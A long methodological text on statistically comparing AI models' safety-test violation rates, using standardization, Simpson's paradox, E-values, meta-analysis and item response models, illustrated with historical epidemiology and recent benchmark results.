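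Scaffolds changed a model's score on a single benchmark by at most 47.5 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on truthfulness. The two rates in CAISI's result, 94% and 8%, are 86 points apart, so a change of settings would have to shift the gap by more than 86 points to reverse the result. Adding a strict filter to one model or removing the other's refusals might do that, but a different prompt template or scoring rule almost certainly would not. Ordinary settings could still change the risk ratio. If they moved each rate 10 points towards the other, to 84% and 18%, the ratio would fall from 11.75 to 4.7.

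## Adjusting for different prompt mixes by standardization

Comparing two models' raw violation rates is fair only if both received the same mix of prompts, but the mixes often differ. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers chose which models to attack. In real use, people bring different tasks to different models. Developers also usually measure their published rates on different prompt sets. A model can therefore have a higher rate only because it received a larger share of difficult prompts.

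This matters because rates can vary more between kinds of request than between models. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five open-weight models for help with 140 harmful schemes in seven domains. On average, the models helped with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems. The domain accounted for 36% of the variance and the model for 15%. Bugaud deliberately chose domains that were likely to differ, so these shares may not hold for other tests. But Mistral Nemo helped with 27% of the trafficking requests and 100% of the surveillance requests, so a tester could get almost any rate in between by changing the mix.

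### How statisticians compared death rates

Statisticians had the same problem when they compared death rates in places with different age structures. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the solution to a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. In December 1843, Chadwick proposed comparing districts by the average age of the people who died there. Four weeks later, the actuary Neison objected that no two districts have the same age distribution. A healthy district full of young families can have a low average age at death because few old people live there.

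Neison proposed two remedies. The first, now called direct standardization, was to apply each district's death rates at each age to the population of London. The second, indirect standardization, was to apply one set of death rates to the different populations. In 1851 Neison used the second method on heavy drinkers. He counted 357 deaths among them, compared with 110 expected at the general population's rates, so their mortality was about 3.2 times as high as expected.

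Adjusting for age alone can still give the wrong answer. In 1882, the Danish statistician Westergaard compared deaths among doctors with the number expected from the death rates of men of the same ages:

| | Doctors' deaths | Expected at national rates | Expected at local rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 108 | 98 | 156 |
| Provincial towns | 159 | 143 | 183 |
| Rural districts | 74 | 60 | 53 |
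| Whole country | 341 | 301 | 392 |

Doctors died 13% more often than other men when compared using national death rates, but 13% less often when compared using local rates. A third of the doctors' years at risk were in Copenhagen, where death rates were high for everybody, so the national comparison made the city's high mortality look like an effect of the profession. The local comparison is better, but its total still doesn't show that rural doctors died 40% more often than their neighbours.

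### Simpson's paradox in a safety test

The mix of prompts in a safety test can make its results misleading. In a hypothetical test, two models each get 1,000 harmful requests, some blunt and the rest disguised, for example as fiction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt requests | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Disguised requests | 60 of 200 (30%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All requests | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |

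Model B is safer than Model A on both blunt and disguised requests, yet its overall rate is 2.1 times as high as A's. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. B looks worse because four-fifths of its requests were disguised, compared with a fifth of A's. Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem. The 95% interval for the raw ratio runs from about 1.6 to 2.8, which makes B appear clearly less safe.

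The demographer Kitagawa's 1955 method splits the raw difference of 8.6 percentage points into two parts. On the average of the two mixes, which is half blunt and half disguised prompts, B's rate is 5.5 points lower than A's. The difference in mix raises B's rate relative to A's by 14.1 points, so the raw difference is 14.1 − 5.5 = 8.6 points.

The reversal can't happen if both models answer the same prompts, since a model that does better in every group then does better overall. An average can still hide a problem in one group. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The overall results showed no such effect, but on questions with ambiguous contexts, the results were significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox,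 although the average hid the damage without reversing it.

Splitting the data into groups is not always right, as Simpson's 1951 paper showed. Simpson imagined a baby playing with a pack of cards and dirtying the red cards and the court cards most. If the pack is divided into clean and dirty cards, a card's colour looks related to whether it is a court card, although the two are unrelated in the full pack. Both properties affect how dirty a card gets, and grouping by a shared effect can create an association that isn't real.

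For a safety test, this means dividing the prompts by features that were fixed before the model answered, such as the topic or wording of the request. Dividing them by answer length would be a mistake. An answer may be long because the model complied, so comparing long answers only with other long answers would remove part of the difference the test is supposed to measure.

### Direct standardization

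The epidemiologists' term for a group of this kind is a stratum. In direct standardization, testers choose one mix of strata, called the standard, and calculate the rate each model would have had on it:

standardized rate = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + … ,

where *r* is the model's violation rate in a stratum and *w* is that stratum's share of the standard mix. The shares add up to 1. With equal weights, A's rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, and B's is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Other standards give other results:

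| Standard mix | Model A | Model B | Ratio (B ÷ A) | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% blunt | 3.4% | 1.95% | 0.57 | −1.5 points |
| A's own mix (80% blunt) | 7.6% | 4.8% | 0.63 | −2.8 points |
| Half and half | 16% | 10.5% | 0.66 | −5.5 points |
| B's own mix (20% blunt) | 24.4% | 16.2% | 0.66 | −8.2 points |

B is safer under every standard. The ratio always lies between 0.5, its value for blunt requests, and 0.67, its value for disguised ones. The difference depends much more on the mix, ranging from 1 point if all requests are blunt to 10 points if all are disguised. Readers therefore need to know the standard to interpret a standardized difference.

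Standardized rates have their own margins of error. The variance of each is the sum of *w*² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* over the strata, where *n* is the number of prompts the model got in that stratum. With equal weights, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.51 to 0.84. Most of the uncertainty comes from A's 200 disguised requests, which are a fifth of its prompts but count for half of its standardized rate. (This treats all runs as independent, so repeated runs of one scenario would widen the interval.)

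### The Mantel-Haenszel ratio

In 1959, Mantel and Haenszel proposed a way to combine strata without choosing a standard population. Their formula was for odds ratios, but a version for risk ratios works the same way. In each stratum, it multiplies each model's number of failures by the number of prompts the other model got, then divides by the total number of prompts in the stratum. The ratio of the two sums is the result. In the example, B's sum is

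(2 × 800 + 160 × 200) ÷ 1,000 = 33.6,

and A's is

(16 × 200 + 60 × 800) ÷ 1,000 = 51.2,

so the ratio is 0.66. It matches the equal-weights result exactly because the formula weights each stratum by the product of the two models' prompt counts divided by their sum. Here that is 160 for both strata.

These weights favour the strata with the most data, which makes the estimate precise, but they don't describe any real mix of requests. If the testers had used ten times as many blunt prompts on both models, the ratio would have fallen to 0.60, although neither model had changed. Keiding and Clayton conclude that the method's usefulness depends on the ratio being roughly the same in every stratum. That assumption is tolerable here, where the ratios are 0.5 and 0.67. If one model were safer on blunt requests and the other on disguised ones, the combined ratio could be close to 1 even though the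 models differed on both kinds of request.

### Indirect standardization

Indirect standardization starts from a reference model's rates. Testers calculate how many failures the reference model would have had on the other model's prompts and compare that with the number observed:

ratio = observed failures ÷ (*n*₁ × *q*₁ + *n*₂ × *q*₂ + …),

where *n* is the number of prompts the tested model got in each stratum and *q* is the reference model's rate there. If A is the reference, it would have failed on 2% of B's 200 blunt requests and 30% of B's 800 disguised ones, or 4 + 240 = 244. B failed on 162. The ratio is 0.66, the same as from direct standardization to B's mix.

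Indirect standardization doesn't require testers to know in which strata the tested model failed. In 1905, British statisticians studying the falling birth rate used Swedish birth rates by age to calculate the expected number of births, because English birth records did not give the mother's age. Similarly, if a developer publishes only a total violation rate and the number of prompts in each category, an outsider who has another model's rates by category can still compare the two models indirectly.

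The drawback appears with a third model. Suppose models C and D both fail on 10% of blunt requests and 15% of disguised ones. C is tested on A's old prompt mix and D on B's.

| | Observed failures | Expected from A's rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C (800 blunt, 200 disguised) | 110 | 76 | 1.45 |
| Model D (200 blunt, 800 disguised) | 140 | 244 | 0.57 |

Each ratio correctly compares a model with A on that model's own prompts. But comparing the two ratios makes C look 2.5 times as unsafe as D, when they are equally safe. The statistician Yule pointed out this problem in 1934 and called the indirect approach "hardly a method of standardisation at all". A leaderboard of many models therefore needs direct standardization, with one set of weights for all of them.

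### Whose mix should supply the weights

Epidemiologists never found a standard population that suited everyone. The International Statistical Institute discussed the choice at several meetings around 1900. In 1915, Pearson and Tocher noted that different standards lead to different answers and that people would usually object to whichever one was chosen. They tried using the data to calculate the weights that made two sets of death rates look most different, but some of the weights were negative.

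For AI models, real traffic is an obvious source of weights. If 95% of the harmful requests a company receives are blunt, the first row of the table above estimates how often each model would fail for that company. To account for severity, testers can multiply each stratum's share of traffic by a severity score and estimate the expected damage. If a harmful answer to a disguised request does ten times as much damage as one to a blunt request, the ratio in the 95% mix rises from 0.57 to 0.65. Severity scores are judgments, and experts may disagree about them by more than a factor of ten.

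Neither approach is suited to measuring the risk from a determined attacker, who will use whatever wording works. Only the disguised requests matter for this threat, and the rates on those are 30% for A and 20% for B. An attacker can usually reword a request more easily than change its purpose, since somebody who wants to make a nerve agent has no use for a phishing email. It therefore makes sense to take the most effective wording within each topic and weight the topics by traffic or severity.

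A plain average also involves a choice of weights. Yule considered the simple average of the death rates at all ages, which is the death rate of an imaginary population with equal numbers of people in every age group. Similarly, a plain average over ten harm categories gives each category 10% of the weight, and splitting one category in two would nearly double its influence. Pooling all the prompts instead weights each category by the number of prompts the testers happened to write for it.

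Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* publishes two scores, a plain average over its tests and an average weighted by a ranking of risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. The weights fall in equal steps from 10 for the first-ranked risk, prompt injection, to 1 for the tenth, attacks that use up computing resources. Publishing both scores is helpful, but a ranking only puts the risks in order, so it doesn't justify treating the first as ten times as important as the last.

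### Reweighting real results

In Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, 20 models answered the same prompts in ten domains, and a model's overall score was the plain average of its safe shares. The top five models were within a percentage point of one another. All models did worst, on average, in a domain called Privacy & Impersonation. The published averages and lowest scores imply that Claude Haiku 3.5 was safe on 45.5% of the prompts in that domain and the next five models on 31.8%. This is enough to recalculate their scores without it:

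| Model | All ten domains | Without Privacy & Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Nova Premier | 85.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 85.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.1% | 88.8% |

Haiku drops from first place to fifth. It beats Sonnet 4 only if the domain counts for more than about 9% of the total, and the plain average gives the domain 10%. The domain has just 22 prompts, so Haiku's advantage there amounts to three answers. Some of those prompts are also debatable. One asks for song lyrics presented as a snippet from Adele's next album, and Contreras acknowledges that developers may see such requests as creative or satirical. A company that shares this view has good reason to give the domain less weight. The domain's weight matters less at the bottom of the table, where Command R came last with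 52.4% and would still be last without the domain, at about 57%.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, tested models on 3,000 requests to misuse scientific knowledge, with 500 in each of six subjects. The table gives the violation rates of three of the models (Claude Opus 4.1 ran without extended reasoning):

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 14.6% | 10.8% | 81.4% |
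| Chemistry | 12.8% | 12.2% | 83.4% |
| Physics | 11.0% | 10.4% | 87.2% |
| Psychology | 13.4% | 14.2% | 80.6% |
| Medicine | 25.6% | 33.2% | 80.6% |
| Pharmacology | 28.8% | 41.8% | 96.4% |
| Equal weights | 17.7% | 20.4% | 84.9% |

With equal weights, Opus is safer than GPT-5. On biology, chemistry and physics alone, GPT-5 is ahead by 11.1% to 12.8%. An agency concerned with weapons might reasonably look only at those three subjects, but the gap there is small enough to be due to chance. Opus's lead in medicine and pharmacology is not. If those two subjects share their part of the weight equally, and the other four do the same, GPT-5 comes out ahead only when medicine and pharmacology together count for less than about 9%. (GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own.)

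DeepSeek-R1 does worse than GPT-5 whatever weights are used. Its rate ranges from 2.3 times GPT-5's in pharmacology to 8.4 times in physics, so any weighted ratio must lie between those two figures. With equal weights, the ratio is 4.2. But a headline writer could truthfully claim anything from "twice" to "eight times" by choosing the subjects.

Capability tests show a similar pattern. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge benchmark in three ways, fixed in advance. The ranking of 15 models stayed the same, and the leader was about 10 points ahead of the runner-up under each weighting. But a change of weights could easily reverse the order of models with close scores, because such models can still differ widely on individual subjects. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), pairs of models with similar totals had a median gap of 1.2 points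 overall but typically differed by about 5 points within a subject. The effect also varies by benchmark. When *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) removed questions from overrepresented subject areas in 19 benchmarks, total scores shifted substantially where models' performance was uneven across areas and stayed comparatively stable elsewhere.

### What standardization needs

Direct standardization requires results from every model in every stratum with nonzero weight. If a model was never tested on blunt requests, testers can't calculate its rate on them and have to limit the comparison to strata in which all the models were tested.

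A stratum with only a few results is nearly as bad. Bugaud also tested five closed models through GitHub's Copilot tool. GPT-5.2 complied less often than GPT-4.1 on average (9.0% against 12.6%). Averaging only the four domains with dedicated criminal laws, weighted equally, reverses the order, with 4.6% for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-4.1. But the reversal comes entirely from GPT-5.2's 18.5% compliance rate for environmental crime, which has a confidence interval from 0% to 44%. Filters had rejected many prompts for GPT-5.2, leaving between 4 and 19 of the 20 scenarios in each domain.

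The missing scenarios are also probably atypical, since a filter presumably rejects the most blatant requests. The 18.5% would fit 5 harmful answers out of 27, from nine scenarios run three times each. If the other 11 scenarios counted as refusals, the rate would be about 8%. Reweighting the remaining answers can't settle which rate is right, because that depends on whether the estimand includes the filter.

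Reweighting works better when prompts drop out for reasons unrelated to the models' safety. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had AI personas rewrite test prompts in different styles, but some prompts ended up with no usable version. The study sorted the original prompts into ten difficulty levels, based on how well all the models did on them, and weighted the surviving prompts to match the original mix. This is direct standardization, which survey researchers call post-stratification.

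The strata also have to be narrow enough for the prompts within each one to be comparable. In Bugaud's labour domain, the open-weight models never helped with exploiting migrants but helped with 84% of requests about monitoring workers. If one model got more of the migrant prompts and another more of the monitoring prompts, standardizing by domain would leave most of the unfairness in place. Westergaard's rule was to keep dividing the data until doing so no longer changed the result. With 20 scenarios per domain, testers will run out of data long before that, and a statistical model that estimates the effects of several features at once may be the only practical option.

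Testers can divide prompts by topic only if someone recorded the topics. Dividing them also doesn't fix grading errors, which need a separate correction before the testers calculate any weighted rate.

### Differences that nobody recorded

Testers can't standardize for a difference they didn't record, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to explain their result. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced a measure for this called the E-value. It is the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment (in a safety test, the choice of model) and the outcome (an unsafe answer) to explain away the result completely.

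The calculation starts from an upper limit on the damage a confounder can do. If a hidden feature is *x* times as common in one model's runs as in the other's, and makes an unsafe answer *y* times as likely, it can multiply the risk ratio by at most

*xy* ÷ (*x* + *y* − 1).

Setting *x* and *y* equal and solving for the value that produces an observed ratio RR gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

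The E-value for a ratio of 12 is 12 + √132, or about 23.5. A hidden instruction could produce the whole ratio if, for example, it made unsafe answers 23.5 times as likely and appeared in all of one model's runs but only 4% of the other's. A ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of only 2.4.

The same formula can test a weaker claim. CRAN's *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions* applies it to 2.5 ÷ 1.5 to find how much confounding would reduce an observed ratio of 2.5 to a true ratio of 1.5, and gets 2.7. For a reduction from 12 to 2, the E-value is 11.5. Testers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. In the earlier example with 24 and 2 unsafe answers, the interval for the ratio of 12 started at 2.9, which gives an E-value of only about 5.

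Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, answer their own question with "Both and neither!" An E-value is calculated by assuming that the confounder biases the result as much as its strength allows, which may be too pessimistic. But it covers only confounding, so a large E-value doesn't rule out bias from the grader or from an unfair selection of prompts. It is also only a transformation of the risk ratio, so two tests with the same ratio have the same E-value, even if one team controlled every setting and the other controlled none. Whether a confounder of that strength is plausible has to be judged separately.

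For AI models, the figure of 23.5 probably overstates how strong a confounder would have to be. A confounder in a medical study, such as smoking, is usually present in both groups but more common in one, whereas a setting in a model comparison often applies to every run of one model and no run of the other. Then *x* is infinite, the upper limit becomes *y*, and a confounder needs a strength of only 12 to explain a ratio of 12. A provider's filter that stopped 11 out of 12 harmful answers would be enough. Testers who suspect a particular setting will learn more from running one of the models with and without it than from calculating an E-value.

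## Combining several tests by meta-analysis

When several safety tests compare the same two models, their risk ratios usually differ. Medical researchers have the same problem with clinical trials of one drug, and they handle it with meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining results from separate studies. The arithmetic works equally well for safety tests, but its assumptions are harder to defend.

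### How medicine pools trials

A meta-analysis compares the treated patients in each trial only with that trial's own control group, and then averages the effects. Pooling the patients from every trial as if they had been in one big trial can reverse the result, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The equivalent for AI is to combine tests that each compared both models under the same conditions. Two violation rates from different papers, one for each model, don't count as such a test.

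*Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (DerSimonian and Laird, 1986) introduced the method that most analysts used for many years. The paper re-examined eight published reviews. Most of the reviewers had pooled their trials without checking whether the treatment had the same effect in all of them. The paper found evidence that the effect differed between trials in five of the nine sets it examined.

A common-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1/*s*², where *s* is the study's standard error. A random-effects model assumes that each study has its own true effect and that these effects vary around an overall mean with variance τ² (tau squared). It weights each study by 1/(*s*² + τ²).

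Analysts estimate τ² from Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances between the *k* results and their common-effect average, each multiplied by its weight:

Q = Σ *w* × (result − average)², where *w* = 1/*s*².

If all the studies share one true effect, Q will be about *k* − 1. DerSimonian and Laird turned the excess into an estimate of the variance:

τ² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) ÷ (Σ*w* − Σ*w*² ÷ Σ*w*), or zero if this is negative.

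A third statistic, I², expresses the same excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) ÷ Q.

The I² statistic, which Higgins and Thompson introduced in 2002, is approximately the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance.

### Five tests that disagree

In an invented example, five tests compare model A with model B and give risk ratios of 12, 4, 3, 1.5 and 0.8. Each has a standard error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. The average of the five logarithms is 1.03, which converts back to a ratio of 2.8. Q is 46.8, although we would expect about 4 if the tests shared one true ratio. This gives a τ² of 0.96 and the following results:

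| Result | Value | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio | 2.8 | On average over these tests, A's rate was 2.8 times B's |
| Common-effect 95% interval | 2.2 to 3.6 | The average is precise for these five tests |
| Random-effects 95% interval | 1.1 to 6.9 | The average over all similar tests is much less certain |
| I² | 91% | Chance explains little of the disagreement |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.09 to 88 | Five such tests say almost nothing about a sixth |

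The five tests evidently don't share one true ratio. If they did, a Q this large would occur about two times in a billion. The common-effect interval therefore can't be an interval for a shared true ratio, but it is still valid for the narrower question of what the average would be if testers repeated the same five tests with fresh prompts of the same kinds.

The random-effects interval is for the mean of a population of tests, from which these five are a sample. Even this interval, 1.1 to 6.9, is too narrow, because the calculation treats τ² as known when five results give only a rough estimate of it. The later Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method allows for that uncertainty and gives an interval from 0.8 to 10. By this method, the five tests don't establish that A is less safe on average.

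A prediction interval estimates where the true ratio of a new, similar test would fall. On the logarithmic scale it is

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the random-effects mean (0.46 here) and *t* comes from Student's distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom *t* is 3.18, so the interval is 1.03 ± 3.45, or 0.09 to 88 as a ratio. Nobody should expect a ratio of 88. The interval is so wide mainly because five results are too few to estimate a spread. The same calculation gives about a one in five chance that a sixth test would find B less safe than A. Running more prompts in the existing tests would hardly narrow the interval, since nearly all of the spread comes from differences between tests.

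The random-effects model also weights tests more equally. Under a common-effect model, a large test with a standard error of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.3, but with random effects and a τ² of 0.96 it gets only 8% more. This is reasonable if each test is one draw from a population of tests, but a hastily assembled benchmark can then count almost as much as a large and careful one.

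### How much disagreement matters

I² measures how much the true effects differ relative to sampling error, so it rises as studies become more precise. Readers often take an I² of 91% to mean that the true effects differ enormously, which *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) calls incorrect. If the true ratios of several tests varied with a τ of only 0.1, most would lie within about 20% of their average. With standard errors of 0.3, I² would be about 10%. If every test used a hundred times as many prompts, the standard errors would fall to 0.03 and I² would rise to about 92%, although the models and the tests had not changed.

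In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) artificially enlarged the trials in a real meta-analysis. I² climbed to nearly 100%, while τ² stayed the same on average. AI benchmarks can easily have thousands of prompts, so an I² above 90% will be common and isn't by itself a reason not to pool the results.

I² is also unstable with few studies, and it depends on which formulas analysts choose. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López got values from 47% to 94%, and the usual formulas gave 92%. They also note that statisticians now prefer other estimators of τ² to DerSimonian and Laird's.

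Asking whether the differences would change a decision is more useful, and τ is better suited to that question because it is on the same scale as the effect. In the 1986 data, the ulcer drug cimetidine raised healing rates by 39 percentage points on average, with a τ of about 12 points, so nearly any plausible trial would have favoured the drug despite the differences between trials. For steroids in alcoholic hepatitis, the average gain in survival was 7.5 points and τ was about 14, so the treatment could plausibly help in one setting and harm in another. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of meta-analyses reported τ or τ².

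Whether the tests appear to agree also depends on the measure of effect. Suppose A's rate is three times B's in every test, and B's rate is 1% in one test, 10% in another and 30% in a third. The risk ratio is the same in all three tests, but the risk differences are 2, 20 and 60 percentage points. DerSimonian and Laird thought this problem unlikely in practice unless control rates vary widely or lie close to zero or one. Safety tests often have both features, so analysts should check whether their conclusion holds for both ratios and differences.

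### Comparing models through a third one

Often no test has compared A with B, but some tests have compared A with a third model, C, and others have compared B with C. Network meta-analysis uses these results to compare A with B indirectly. If A's rate is 6 times C's in one test and B's is twice C's in another, the indirect estimate is that A's rate is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 times B's. The variances of the log ratios add, so if each log ratio has a standard error of 0.3, the indirect one has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. The 95% interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's is then 1.3 to 6.9.

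The calculation relies on an assumption called consistency, which is that A would also have had 6 times C's rate in the test that compared B with C. Different levels of difficulty can make that impossible:

| | Model C | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 10% | 60% | not run |
| Test 2 | 40% | not run | 80% |

Six times C's rate in test 2 would be 240%. A's rate cannot exceed 100%, so in that test it is at most 1.25 times B's, not 3 times. Using odds ratios avoids impossible rates and gives a predicted rate of 90% for A in test 2. But that prediction is right only if the odds ratio between A and C is the same in both tests, and we cannot check that with these data.

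A direct test of A against B provides a check on the indirect estimate, though often a weak one. If the direct test gave a ratio of 1.2, also with a standard error of 0.3, the two estimates would differ by a factor of 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so a conventional significance test would not detect an inconsistency.

Researchers have applied the method to AI models in medicine, where studies of accuracy had reached conflicting conclusions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*. Another paper, *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, used GPT-4 as the common comparator and ranked models by P-score, which reflects how likely a model is to outperform the others. OpenAI's o1 ranked first (0.968) and DeepSeek-R1 second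 (0.923). A P-score doesn't show how large a model's lead is, so a tiny but certain advantage can produce a score near 1.

This method suits licensing exams better than safety tests, because exams have an answer key. Even if two exams differ in difficulty, they share a standard for correct answers, which two safety tests may lack. The bridging model also has to be the same version, in the same configuration, in every test.

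### AILuminate's reference systems

One public benchmark builds a shared comparator into its grades. AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, and tests chatbots with single prompts in 12 hazard categories. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, its grades depend mainly on a system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system:

| Grade | Violation rate |
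|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% in absolute terms |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

To build the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It then uses the higher of their two violation rates, overall and for each hazard. At least two small open systems therefore always get a grade of Good or better.

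Since all systems get the same prompts, this design avoids the consistency problem within one version of the benchmark. Dividing every rate by the same number also keeps their order. But the grades are coarse. Two systems graded Good can have violation rates that differ almost threefold, while systems at 1.45 and 1.55 times the reference rate get different grades. Grades from different years also aren't directly comparable, because MLCommons expects the reference to improve. A system with a 5% violation rate is graded Good when the reference rate is 4%, but Fair when it is 2%.

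MLCommons tuned its AI grader to miss few unsafe answers, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has much less effect on grades because the reference has the same bias. That is only partly right, because false alarms distort ratios. With a false-positive rate of 3% and no misses, a system with a true unsafe-answer rate of 1% and a reference with 3% would have measured rates of about 4% and 6%. The ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.67, and the grade would fall from Very Good to Good.

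Under the same assumption, a perfectly safe system would have a measured rate of 3% and could never earn an Excellent grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system has earned that grade on the main benchmark or under jailbreak attacks. Real violations probably account for much of this, but the grader's errors could prevent an Excellent grade even without them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's error band can span several grades.

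### Linking tests with an item response model

Meta-analysis uses one summary result from each test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses the answer to every question. It can compare students who took different exams if the exams have enough students or questions in common.

CAISI uses the simplest version to combine capability benchmarks. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

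1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. If a model took only some of the tests, the fit accounts for how hard those tests were, as estimated from other models' results. For its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five domains. It ran DeepSeek on only some of its 285 hacking puzzles and used the fitted statistical model to estimate a score of 32% for the full set. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar index of capabilities.

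The formula implies that the odds ratio between two models is the same on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so Opus should have about three times DeepSeek's odds on any task. But DeepSeek, as noted earlier, did better on all three mathematics tests. This inaccuracy may be tolerable in a summary of general capability, since strong models tend to do well on most tasks.

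*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that safety is different. It analysed answers from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. The prompts differed about tenfold in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones. A two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying θ − δ by a discrimination *a*. If two AI models differ by 1 in θ, their odds of a safe answer differ by a factor of 1.6 on a prompt with an *a* of 0.5, and by 148 on a prompt with an *a* of 5.

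The larger problem is that the eight benchmarks measured several different things, which a better formula doesn't fix. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, while three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless ones. A single safety score would therefore mix abilities that are negatively correlated.

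The "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals, so its label could be misleading. The factor joins AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that used string matching to grade answers.

Other tests may mainly measure something other than safety. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Including BBQ in a pooled safety comparison would therefore favour models that reason better. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might have produced other dimensions.

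The small number of models is another limit, since few safety tests include even a hundred, whereas an exam may have thousands of students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when the set of models is small or has an unusual spread of ability. Even with 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to add statistical constraints to get stable estimates.

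CAISI uses the method only for capability. Its report on GLM-5.2 gives the hijacking, hacking and biology safeguard results separately, which seems right. A two-parameter model could reasonably link tests of one behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are good candidates, because the models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Extending the scale to hijacking or truthfulness would produce a number without a clear meaning.

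### What the benchmarks are a sample of

DerSimonian and Laird treat the trials in a meta-analysis as a sample from a population of possible trials. Safety benchmarks are not a random sample of possible benchmarks, because researchers build them where prompts are easy to write or a topic is in the news. An average over the existing benchmarks therefore reflects what researchers chose to test as much as how safe the models are.

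Medical trials aren't a random sample either, but statisticians still find random-effects models useful for them. They rely on the weaker assumption that, before seeing the results, they have no reason to expect a larger effect in one trial than in another. That can be plausible for six trials of aspirin after a heart attack, but it is hard to believe for a hijacking test and a social bias test. In the invented example, if we knew that the ratios of 12 and 4 came from hijacking tests and the others from direct requests, we would not use the average of all five to predict a third hijacking result.

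DerSimonian and Laird suggest including such differences in the analysis. Splitting the tests into hijacking and direct requests gives pooled ratios of 6.9 and 1.5, respectively, and accounts for about two-thirds of Q. But there are 15 ways to divide five tests into two groups, and an analyst who tries them all will probably find one that appears to explain much of the variation. The grouping is convincing only if the analyst chose it before seeing the results.

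Benchmarks often borrow one another's prompts and use the same AI grader, so their errors are not independent. If the errors of five tests have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only about as precise as the average of 1.7 independent tests. Shared errors also make results agree. If five tests use a grader that mistakes one model's polite redirections for compliance, all five ratios may be wrong in the same direction while I² is 0%.

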